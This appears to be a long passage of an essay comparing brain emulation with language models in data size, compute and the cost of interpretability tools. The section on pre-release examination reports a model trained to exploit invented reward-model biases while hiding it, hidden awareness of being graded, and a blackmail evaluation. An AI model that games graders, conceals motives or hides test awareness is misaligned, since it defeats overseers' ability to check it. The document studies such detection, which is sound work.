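Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has 128 attention units called heads, and each head produces 512 numbers, which adds 4.0 million values per token across all layers. A record of the four-list stream, the expert units and the attention heads comes to 7.1 million values, or 14 megabytes, per token. At 50 tokens per second, that is 0.7 gigabytes per second. This record leaves out some intermediate steps but contains most of what researchers would want to examine.

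Operators don't need to store any of this if they keep the text, because running it through the model again recreates the activations. The text also contains the result of every random choice of token, so operators don't need the random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits identify each one, and an hour of writing at 50 tokens per second takes up less than 400 kilobytes. DeepSeek-AI wrote its software so that a token gives exactly the same bits regardless of which other requests the chips are processing. This solves, for a language model, the rounding problem that would make an emulation hard to replay.

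### The attention cache and the computing per token

Attention uses results that the model computed for earlier tokens and stored in its attention cache. This cache makes up most of a language model's state. In a common design it grows by hundreds of kilobytes per token, but DeepSeek-AI has compressed it heavily.

About half of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's layers merge every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers, and the rest merge every 128. An entry takes 576 bytes, because 64 of its numbers use 2 bytes each and the other 448 use one. The first kind of layer also keeps a short index for finding relevant entries, which adds 64 bytes per entry if the program stores it in a 4-bit format. The cost per token is then

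30 layers × (576 + 64) ÷ 4 + 31 layers × 576 ÷ 128 ≈ 4,900 bytes

or about 5 gigabytes at the model's limit of a million tokens. The layers also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, but that takes only about 4.5 megabytes however long the text is. This calculation agrees with DeepSeek-AI's statement that the cache is about 2% of the size of a common design. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek-AI reports just 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than for the company's first model.

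Engineers can train a language model to work with a compressed cache. The builders of an emulation would have much less freedom to shrink its state, because that state has to preserve whatever determines the original brain's behaviour.

The amount of computing follows from the number of active parameters. The model multiplies each one by an activation and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations:

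2 × 49 billion ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

At 10^11 FLOP per token, a model generating 50 tokens per second uses 5 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Attention adds more when the text is long, though in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, going from 4,000 to a million tokens of text raises the total per token by only a quarter.

### One brain against one model

The table compares a brain emulation running at normal speed with a language model generating 50 tokens per second for one user. The emulation's figures come from the estimates for 2025-style models, which assume neurons average one spike per second.

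| Measure | Brain emulation | Language model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed description, number of items | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | 2.8 × 10^12 parameters (Kimi K3) | 36 to 360 |
| Fixed description, bytes | 1.3 to 12.5 petabytes | 1.4 terabytes (Kimi K3) | 900 to 9,000 |
| State at one instant | 1 to 3 petabytes | 5 gigabytes (DeepSeek-V4-Pro after a million tokens) | 200,000 to 600,000 |
| Basic activity trace | 0.7 terabytes per second (spike list) | 44 megabytes per second (layer inputs) | 16,000 |
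| Fuller activity trace | 172 terabytes per second (voltages at 1 kHz) | 0.7 gigabytes per second (stream, experts and heads) | 240,000 |
| Computing | 10^19 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^12 FLOP per second | 2 million |

The brain's description has only one or two orders of magnitude more items than the largest open model's. If Musk's 10-trillion-parameter model comes out, the gap will narrow to a factor of between 10 and 100. The ratio in bytes is about 25 times higher than the ratio in items, because the brain's description has to store an address for each synapse. Kimi K3's parameters don't need addresses because they sit in regular grids, where a parameter's position determines what it connects, and each takes half a byte.

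The gap is much wider for the state, because an emulation's state includes variables for every synapse, while a language model's parameters stay fixed and its cache starts each conversation empty.

The ratios for activity depend heavily on how fast the model runs. At 500 tokens per second, the ratio for the basic trace would fall to 1,600. It would rise if both systems had to produce the same amount of speech. A person who speaks 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second, so the spike list comes to about 200 gigabytes per spoken token, about 240,000 times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's layer inputs for one token. But the brain is also seeing, moving and regulating the body during that time. Comparing totals also avoids the dependence on model speed. Reading a million-token text produces 0.87 terabytes of layer inputs, and the emulation's spike list would reach that size in about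 1.3 seconds.

The computing ratio, about two million, is the least certain. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive could cut it by up to about thirtyfold, to about 70,000. Carlsmith estimates that matching the brain's performance would take 10^15 FLOP per second, only 200 times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate. So most of the two-million-fold gap comes from the extra computing needed to imitate biology step by step, and the gap is a poor measure of how much useful computing the brain does.

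### One brain against a whole service

The many simultaneous conversations on a popular language model can together produce more activity than one brain. At 0.87 megabytes per token, a service produces as much data as the emulation's spike list when it processes about 790,000 tokens per second, or 68 billion a day. That is about 16,000 users receiving replies at the same time.

Large companies passed that level some time ago. Google announced in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, which is about 43 trillion a day or 500 million per second. Google does not publish its models' dimensions, and many of those tokens probably went through models much smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If they had all gone through a model of that size, the service would have produced

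5 × 10^8 tokens per second × 0.87 megabytes ≈ 440 terabytes per second

of layer inputs. That is more than 600 times the spike list, 2.5 times the record of every neuron's voltage, and about the same as saving one variable per synapse whenever a spike arrives. The computing would be 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, five times the estimate for an emulation.

Saving a day of those layer inputs would take 38 exabytes, so six days would fill all the storage that Seagate ships in a quarter. A day of the text, at 17 bits per token, takes only 92 terabytes, and the drives to hold it would cost less than $2,000 at the October 2026 price. A company could therefore keep the text and recompute the activations of any conversation it wanted to study.

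A model's description stays the same size however many people use it, because all copies have the same parameters. Its state grows with the number of conversations, but slowly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need 400,000 simultaneous conversations of a million tokens each, or about 37 million of 10,000 tokens each, to fill 2 petabytes with attention caches.

The service's data would also be easier to divide up than an emulation's, even if their activity traces were equally large. One user's conversation normally has no effect on the activations in another's, so a researcher can study a sample of conversations without missing any causes of the activations in it. A brain's neurons all belong to one connected system, so a sample of them leaves out most of the inputs that made the sampled neurons fire.

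### Whether a synapse is comparable to a parameter

Comparing the number of synapses with the number of parameters assumes that one synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter. One way to test this is to compare how much information each holds.

Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated the information in a synapse from its size, which is closely related to its strength. In a small block of rat hippocampus, they found pairs of synapses that the same axon had made onto the same dendrite. Two such synapses have had nearly the same history of spikes, so any difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets them. The differences were small. Over the full range of sizes in the block, the team calculated that about 26 sizes were distinguishable, which gives

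log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse

This estimate is based on a small number of pairs from one region of a rat's brain. If it held throughout the human brain, synapse sizes would carry about 59 terabytes of information for 10^14 synapses and 590 terabytes for 10^15.

Researchers have measured how much a language model can memorise per parameter by training it on data whose information content they know. Li cites two results: Allen-Zhu and Li (a different Li) found about 2 bits per parameter using invented facts, and Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 with another method. Benjamin and Lawrence add that Allen-Zhu and Li found only 1.4 bits for mixture-of-experts models. At 1.4 to 3.6 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 could memorise between 0.5 and 1.3 terabytes. Synapse sizes in a human brain would then hold about 50 to 1,200 times as much information, which is not very different from the 36 to 360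 times given by the simple count.

But the figure for synapses is based on how many settings can be distinguished, while the figure for parameters is how much information a trained network can recall. A fairer comparison for the 4.7 bits is the 4-bit format in which Kimi K3 stores its parameters, which makes a synapse and a parameter almost equal. Nobody has measured how many bits per synapse a brain can recall, and it could be far below 4.7.

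The comparison also leaves out the brain's wiring. Recording which neuron a synapse connects to takes 37 bits, nearly eight times as many as recording the synapse's size. The actual information content is much lower, because neurons mostly connect to their neighbours and follow rules about which types they contact. Still, some of what a brain has learned may be stored in which connections exist. Kimi K3's parameters have no equivalent, since its developers fixed the layout before training.

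Synapses and parameters also belong to networks of different shapes. If an expert unit is the nearest thing in DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a neuron, the model has

61 layers × 385 experts × 3,072 = 72 million units

Each unit uses three rows of 7,168 parameters, about 21,500 in total. Multiplying that by the number of units gives 1.55 trillion, so the experts account for nearly all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex has about 9,300 synapses per neuron, within a factor of three of the model's parameters per unit. The brain has more connections in total because it has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the model has units, though most of those neurons are cerebellar granule cells with very few inputs.

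Parameters and synapses are also used at similar rates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 3% of its parameters for each token, so at 50 tokens per second it uses an average parameter about 1.5 times a second. A synapse receives about one spike per second at the working average. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because a model that generated tokens faster would use its parameters more often. Each use multiplies a parameter by another number and leaves the parameter unchanged, whereas a synapse's effect can vary from spike to spike and its strength can change with use.

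The number of parameters needed to reproduce all this depends on the level of detail. The ratio of 36 to 360 is therefore best read as comparing the number of adjustable connections in the two systems. It does not measure how many parameters a language model would need to do what a brain does, or how much harder a brain would be to understand.

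## What interpretability tools cost on language models

Probes are the cheapest way to find out what a language model's activations mean. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody chose in advance, and attribution graphs trace how such features combine to produce one token. Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents, and they increasingly use another language model to do it.

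The calculated costs below are for a model with the same dimensions as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 61 layers and a width of 7,168 and uses about 10^11 FLOP per token. They are based on an H100 that costs $2 an hour, the rate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, and runs at half its peak speed, or about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

### Probes

To build a probe for deception, say, a researcher collects some texts that are deceptive and some that are not, runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer. A standard fitting method then looks for weights w and a constant b such that

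p = σ(w · x + b)

is close to 1 for the deceptive texts and close to 0 for the others. Here x is the list of activations, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Saving one list for each of ten thousand examples takes 143 megabytes. The finished probe has 7,169 numbers, and applying it takes about 14,000 FLOP per token, roughly one seven-millionth of what the model uses. Even a thousand probes at every layer would add less than 1% to the model's compute. Storage and compute both grow in proportion to the model's width, the number of tokens and the number of layers the researcher reads.

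On the Latent Space podcast, two employees of the interpretability company Goodfire described lightweight probes that add almost no delay to a running model. Web Directions' summary of the interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, adds that the Japanese company Rakuten uses Goodfire's work in production to detect personal data in several languages. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these claims, but the arithmetic supports the one about delay.

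Most of the human work in probing goes into choosing the question and labelling the examples. A probe can't reveal a property that nobody thought to look for. It can also detect information in the activations that the model never uses, so a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, because models represent more concepts than they have units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the version that Google uses. It has two steps:

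f = J(W_enc · x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The first step turns the activations x into a much longer list f, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. J sets every number below a learned threshold to zero, which leaves only a few features active. The second step uses those few to build x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts the two grids of parameters, W_enc and W_dec, to reduce

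‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features.

A dictionary with a million features for a model of width 7,168 has about 14 billion parameters. Few of those features are active on any one token (Gemma Scope 2 aims for 10 to 150), so the output is small. Storing the indices and strengths of 50 features takes about 250 bytes, compared with 14 kilobytes for the activations themselves. But finding those 50 requires checking all million, which takes 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 14% of the model's own computing. With a dictionary that size at every layer, the analysis would need nearly nine times as much computing as the model.

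The activations for training take up

tokens × layers × places read in each layer × width × 2 bytes

Saving one list per layer for 3 billion tokens would take 2.6 petabytes, or about $50,000 of hard drives at the October 2026 price. Training a dictionary takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a million-feature dictionary for one layer would need 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 145 H100-hours, or $290, and dictionaries for all 61 layers would cost about $18,000. Real projects cost more because teams train many versions, with different sizes and numbers of active features.

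### Gemma Scope 2

Google's Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of the open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The five models together have 44 billion parameters, so the tools have over 20 times as many as the models they analyse.

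The team trained dictionaries at three places in every layer: the output of attention, the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) and the residual stream after both. Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 features. At four layers of each model, the team also trained residual-stream dictionaries with up to a million features. It then trained dictionaries for the chat versions of the models, starting from the finished ones instead of from scratch.

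Hard drives for 110 petabytes would cost about $2.1 million at $19 per terabyte. The finished dictionaries are much smaller, since a trillion parameters at 4 bytes each take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one drive. The activations are needed only during training, but storing them makes sense because many dictionaries can be trained on the same ones. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing as it had taken to train Gemma 2 9B, and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. The stored data grew about fivefold, to 110 petabytes, in the second release.

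### Dictionaries for much larger models

Large dictionaries have existed since at least 2024, when OpenAI trained one with 16 million features for GPT-4 and Anthropic trained one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Goodfire later trained two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and released them openly with *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*.

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described a dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters. The company saved the activations of a single layer for 3 billion tokens. These activations took up 33 terabytes after compression, and ten machines with eight GPUs each saved them in about six hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, those 480 GPU-hours would cost about $1,000.

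Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would have taken close to a week on the same machines. Its engineers modified SGLang, a program for running language models efficiently, and fed it existing text, which a model can process many tokens at a time instead of one by one as when it writes new text. The program copied the activations to a spare area of GPU memory and moved them to disk in the background, so the model could keep running. Most of the remaining difficulty was in matching each list of activations to its token, because SGLang splits long texts and mixes pieces of different ones together.

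The company steered the model's reasoning while it ran by turning the dictionary's features up or down. The run is good evidence that computing power is no obstacle to studying one layer of a trillion-parameter model. It is weak evidence about how much of that layer the dictionary explains, because the company did not report how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations.

### How much the reconstruction loses

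To test a dictionary, researchers can replace a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, run the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. McDougall and colleagues did this on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each. Their dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output missed similar shares of the variation in the activations, but replacing the residual stream harmed prediction more than replacing either of the outputs. This makes sense because later layers depend on the residual stream for nearly everything, while each output is only one contribution to it.

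Wider dictionaries and more active features reduce the loss. But OpenAI found in 2024 that GPT-4, when run with a 16-million-feature reconstruction, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing. Such results are hard to interpret because the missing part might be noise or exactly what a researcher is looking for. McDougall and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

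### Reading what the dictionary finds

A dictionary produces a separate list of features for every token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about punctuation or exact wording.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the residual stream of a 7-billion-parameter model over each whole turn of a conversation and trained a dictionary on the averages. If 50 features are active at a time, a turn of 1,000 tokens then gives 50 features to read instead of up to 50,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But averaging loses some detail. When the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones.

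### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing how a model produces a particular token. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing existing activations. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

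Next, they run a prompt through the model and record which features are active. They keep the model's attention patterns fixed and add correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. With those held constant, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The features and influences form a graph. A program prunes it to about one in 10 of the features and one in 500 of the connections, while keeping roughly 80% of the influence on the answer. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so a researcher groups similar features by hand. The researcher then changes some of the features in the original model to check whether the predicted effects occur.

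Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph contained one path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento.

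#### Computing

Training the transcoder is the main fixed cost. Because features can write to all later layers, a transcoder has about

features × width × (1 + layers ÷ 2)

parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, trained on a billion tokens, would need 210 H100-hours. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours. The formula, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, agrees with both to within a few per cent.

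The largest documented transcoder, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. A similar transcoder sized for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have 6.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model itself, and training it would take about 365,000 H100-hours, or $730,000. Programs that skip inactive features could reduce the computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or about thirty here, but they would still have to store all the parameters. McDougall and colleagues used such a program, but still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. Neuronpedia, a site for sharing interpretability tools, lists open cross-layer transcoders for models of about 1 and 2 billion parameters.

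Each graph also takes computing, and the amount rises steeply with the length of the prompt. The program runs the model backwards once for every active feature, and there are roughly a hundred per token. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore needs about 10,000 backward runs, or 10^17 FLOP, which takes about three and a half minutes on an H100. A prompt 100 times longer needs 100 times as many runs, each with 100 times as much computing, so explaining a single token takes about 560 H100-hours, or $1,100. The graph could also have up to 5 × 10^11 connections, which would fill 2 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Ameisen and colleagues avoid most of this on longer prompts by starting from the answer and following only the strongest influences.

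#### Human work and quality

Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours. Checking the result takes longer. A model writing 50 tokens per second produces 180,000 tokens in an hour, and one person would need at least a century of working hours to study a graph for each token.

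Much of that work would currently be wasted. The team reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and thinks even these findings capture only a small part of the mechanism.

An 18-layer research model chose the same next token as before in only 50% of cases when a 10-million-feature transcoder replaced its MLPs. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Correction terms make the graph for a single prompt reproduce the model's output exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms.

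### Labelling with another model

A dictionary identifies its features only by number. To explain a feature, McDougall and colleagues give a language model some passages in which it is active and some in which it is not, and ask the model to write an explanation. They then give a model the explanation and a shuffled list of passages, and ask it to pick out the ones that activate the feature, which it can do correctly if the explanation is good. They found that features that are active less often tend to be slightly easier to explain.

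The cost of labelling and scoring features grows with the number of features, not with the amount of text the model later processes. If each feature takes 5,000 tokens, thirty million features would need 150 billion tokens, about as many as Google's products processed every five minutes in October 2025. Processing them with a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 8,400 H100-hours, or $17,000. If people did the work instead, spending five minutes on each feature, they would need 2.5 million hours.

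These scores have a serious weakness. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a paper titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. If a model with random parameters can yield features that score as well as a trained model's, a high score does not prove that a feature is part of anything the model has learned to do.

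#### Describing activations directly

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use language models instead of a dictionary. They train one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in words, and part of another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more useful information the description must contain. After training, the descriptions preserve 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

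For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours. Using the finished system is the compute-intensive part. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing one activation list takes about 5 × 10^13 FLOP on a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, over three billion times as much as a probe uses. The team considers it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

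The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about a dynasty, one might name a king the text never mentions. The team found that false claims usually fit the text's general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. A careful reader therefore needs several of these expensive descriptions to support one conclusion.

### Dictionaries against simpler tools

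Dictionaries cost far more than probes, but they often reveal nothing that probes miss when the task is to detect a known property. Ameisen and colleagues, who rely on a related method, list poor performance on classification and steering among the known problems of sparse autoencoders. The Goodfire employees described detection tasks on which dictionaries did worse than probes trained on the raw activations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* concludes that dictionaries generally failed to beat simpler methods in practical work such as lie detection.

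The case for dictionaries is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. The training documents described 52 invented biases in the system that scores a model's answers during training, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to exploit many of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to find the motive using different sets of tools.

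Access to a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help the agent. With it, the agent found features for individual biases but not for the motive that connected them. Written descriptions of activations helped, even when the agent could not see the training data. But when the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, plain text search usually found the answer almost at once, and the descriptions added nothing. This suggests that searching the training documents is sometimes cheaper than analysing the model. However, this was one test on one model with an artificial flaw, and the sparse autoencoder was trained on general text that did not include the invented documents.

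### What laboratories examine before release

Developers of leading models publish system cards, long reports on the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covered internal signs that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so, and that it was thinking about how its answers would be graded. Anthropic also used probes for emotions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, the main sparse autoencoder read only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

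The June card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as two configurations of the same model. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, summarises one of the card's findings. In coding exercises where cheating the grader was a high risk, interpretability tools detected hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes. The model almost never put this awareness into words, so someone reading only its output would have missed most of it.

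The earlier work on Claude Opus 4.6 gives a better idea of how much Anthropic examines. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations for 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned being tested. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations.

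On one evaluation, which gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the method detected less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the sample of 50 tokens often missed the passage where the model mentioned the test.

### Which limits more computing would remove

| Tool | Model studied | Layers | Size of the run | Reported quality |
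|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All | 110 petabytes stored, over a trillion parameters trained | Varies with place and size |
| Dictionary, Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking, about a trillion parameters | One | 33 terabytes stored, 480 GPU-hours to collect | Not reported |
| Attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not published | All | 30 million features | Satisfying for about a quarter of prompts |
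| Written descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | One | 576 H100-hours for the main training stage | 71% of variation preserved |

With more computing, researchers could describe more tokens and so avoid misses like the one in the blackmail test. They could also study more layers, which matters because what they find can depend on the layer. In the hidden-motive test, descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. A large company could probably afford the extra computing, since most of the costs calculated here are below a million dollars.

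People's time is a tighter limit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that the outputs of dictionaries and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", so someone has to interpret them. AI agents may reduce this work. In the hidden-motive test, an agent did the whole investigation, and people only checked a sample of its reports to calibrate the automatic grading.

Other problems would remain however much computing power researchers had. Attribution graphs keep attention patterns fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several known failures of sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. A larger autoencoder trained in the same way could still have these faults.

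A transcoder can also produce the right output through different steps from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week project, found that transcoders can learn features that skip steps the model takes. The pressure to use few features encourages this, because skipping a step takes fewer features than representing it. The project's evidence from real language models is preliminary, but it includes cases in which two kinds of transcoder gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

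These faults matter most when an investigation finds no problem. Lindsey and colleagues think their method would very likely miss computation that matters for safety. They write that finding no problem with it would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

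## What analysis of recorded and mapped brains has shown

Neuroscientists have far less data than an emulation would produce. Their largest recordings cover about a million neurons and show spikes only indirectly. But the data come from real brains, and the computation needed for some common methods of analysis already grows much faster than the number of neurons.

### Processing a recording

Most of the largest recordings use calcium imaging. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so researchers genetically alter neurons to make a protein that lights up when it binds calcium, then film the brain through a microscope. One widely used version of the protein takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and another 150 to fade by half, so several spikes in quick succession blur into one flash.

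A two-hour session at 30 frames per second produces between 500 gigabytes and 2 terabytes of raw data, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Software then has to correct for movements of the brain, find the cells and turn the film into one activity trace per neuron. They give these requirements:

| Neurons | Hardware | Time to process one hour of recording |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A workstation with a high-end GPU | About 1 hour |
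| 100,000 | Several GPUs and at least 128 gigabytes of memory | 3 to 5 hours |
| 1,000,000 | A distributed system with at least 1 terabyte of memory | 10 to 20 hours |

The times understate how fast the work grows, because each row also assumes more hardware than the one above.

An emulation would avoid nearly all of this work, because there would be no movement to correct and no cells to find. Its operators would still have to look for relationships among the neurons, which is the part of the work that grows most steeply.

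### Why pairwise methods grow with the square of the neuron count

Researchers often begin by asking which neurons tend to be active together. They calculate a correlation for every pair, a number between −1 and 1. A network of N neurons has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many neurons have about a hundred times as many pairs. A full table for 100,000 neurons, with a row and a column for each, takes

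100,000² × 8 bytes = 8 × 10^10 bytes

or 80 gigabytes, the figure that Zanichelli and colleagues give. Half of the table is redundant, because the correlation of A with B is the same as that of B with A. Dropping that half and using 4-byte numbers would cut the table to 20 gigabytes. But the same compact format takes 2 terabytes for a million neurons, and for a whole human brain it would take about as much space as all the world's digital storage.

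The arithmetic is less of a problem at this size. Each correlation takes roughly two FLOP per frame. A two-hour recording at 30 frames per second has 216,000 frames, so the table for 100,000 neurons needs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or four seconds on an H100 at half its peak speed. A million neurons would need about seven minutes. Methods that compare neurons three at a time need much more computation, since 100,000 neurons form 170 trillion triples.

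Zanichelli and colleagues think that analysing millions or billions of neurons would take fundamentally new algorithms. For some purposes, though, researchers can already avoid building a full table of the correlations between neurons. One recording of a zebrafish brain has 71,721 neurons and 7,879 frames. Its full correlation table would have 5.1 billion entries, all calculated from 565 million measurements. A researcher can keep the measurements and calculate a correlation only when someone needs it. To find the main patterns of activity, the researcher can compare frames instead of neurons, which needs a table of only 62 million entries. That table is smaller because the recording has far fewer frames than neurons. Comparing frames would help less with an emulation, which at one sample per millisecond would produce 86 million frames in a simulated day.

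### Measuring how far activity can be compressed

A recording of neurons is easier to compress when their activity rises and falls together than when each neuron varies independently. Neuroscientists measure this with dimensionality, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe the activity.

The usual method is principal component analysis. It treats the activity at one moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so that a recording becomes a cloud of points. The method finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the next greatest spread, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these directions, a common measure called the participation ratio is

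D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

D is 3 when the three variances are equal and 1 when the cloud lies along a single line. Clouds with different shapes can have the same D. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* that variances of 7, 7 and 1 give the same D, 2.3, as variances of 9, 3 and 3.

Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, use an equivalent formula that shows how D depends on the number of neurons:

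D = N ÷ [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)]

Here v measures how much the neurons differ in variance, m is the average covariance between pairs, and s measures how much the covariances differ from pair to pair, all relative to the neurons' average variance. If m and s stay the same as N grows, D approaches 1/(m² + s²). For example, if m is close to zero and s is 0.05, D cannot exceed 400, even with a billion neurons. Correlations that are negligible in any single pair can therefore limit D for the whole network.

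### Whether dimensionality levels off

Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016) found in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* that recordings of tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant patterns that a population shares. Larger recordings have since produced two apparently opposite results.

Dahmen and colleagues analysed electrode recordings of 125 to 520 neurons at a time from the visual cortex of mice that looked at a grey screen and could run on a treadmill. When they used the formula to extrapolate to 10,000 neurons, D levelled off within a few thousand. They checked the extrapolation on calcium recordings from another part of the cortex, where a prediction from 275 neurons agreed well with measurements of up to 10,000. The resulting dimensionality is low compared with the number of neurons, but still at least in the hundreds.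 Wang and colleagues also found that D levels off in whole-brain recordings of zebrafish larvae, although each of the roughly 2,000 "neurons" they recorded per fish was probably a small group of cells.

By contrast, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* that dimensionality kept growing as they included more neurons, up to a million across the mouse cortex. About half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animals' behaviour, and the rest was spread over thousands. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* reports that more than 90% of the dimensions had no connection with the mice's spontaneous movements or what they sensed. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggests that these dimensions might reflect internal states such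 as hunger or motivation, but says that nobody knows.

Much of the conflict comes from how the teams count dimensions. Manley and colleagues split the neurons into two groups and looked for patterns in one group that reliably accompany patterns in the other. They counted every pattern that stood out from the noise, however small. The participation ratio, D, gives small patterns almost no weight. Suppose half of the variance is spread equally across 16 dimensions and the other half across 5,000. The count is 5,016, but D is only 64. Doubling the number of small dimensions to 10,000 nearly doubles the count but leaves D at 64. Wang and colleagues note that Manley's team itself reported that estimates based on principal components often level off.

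How D grows also depends on which neurons are chosen. Wang and colleagues found that D levels off when they pick neurons at random from the whole brain, but keeps growing when they start with a cluster of similar neurons and gradually widen it. Filming everything in one region with a microscope gives a result somewhere in between.

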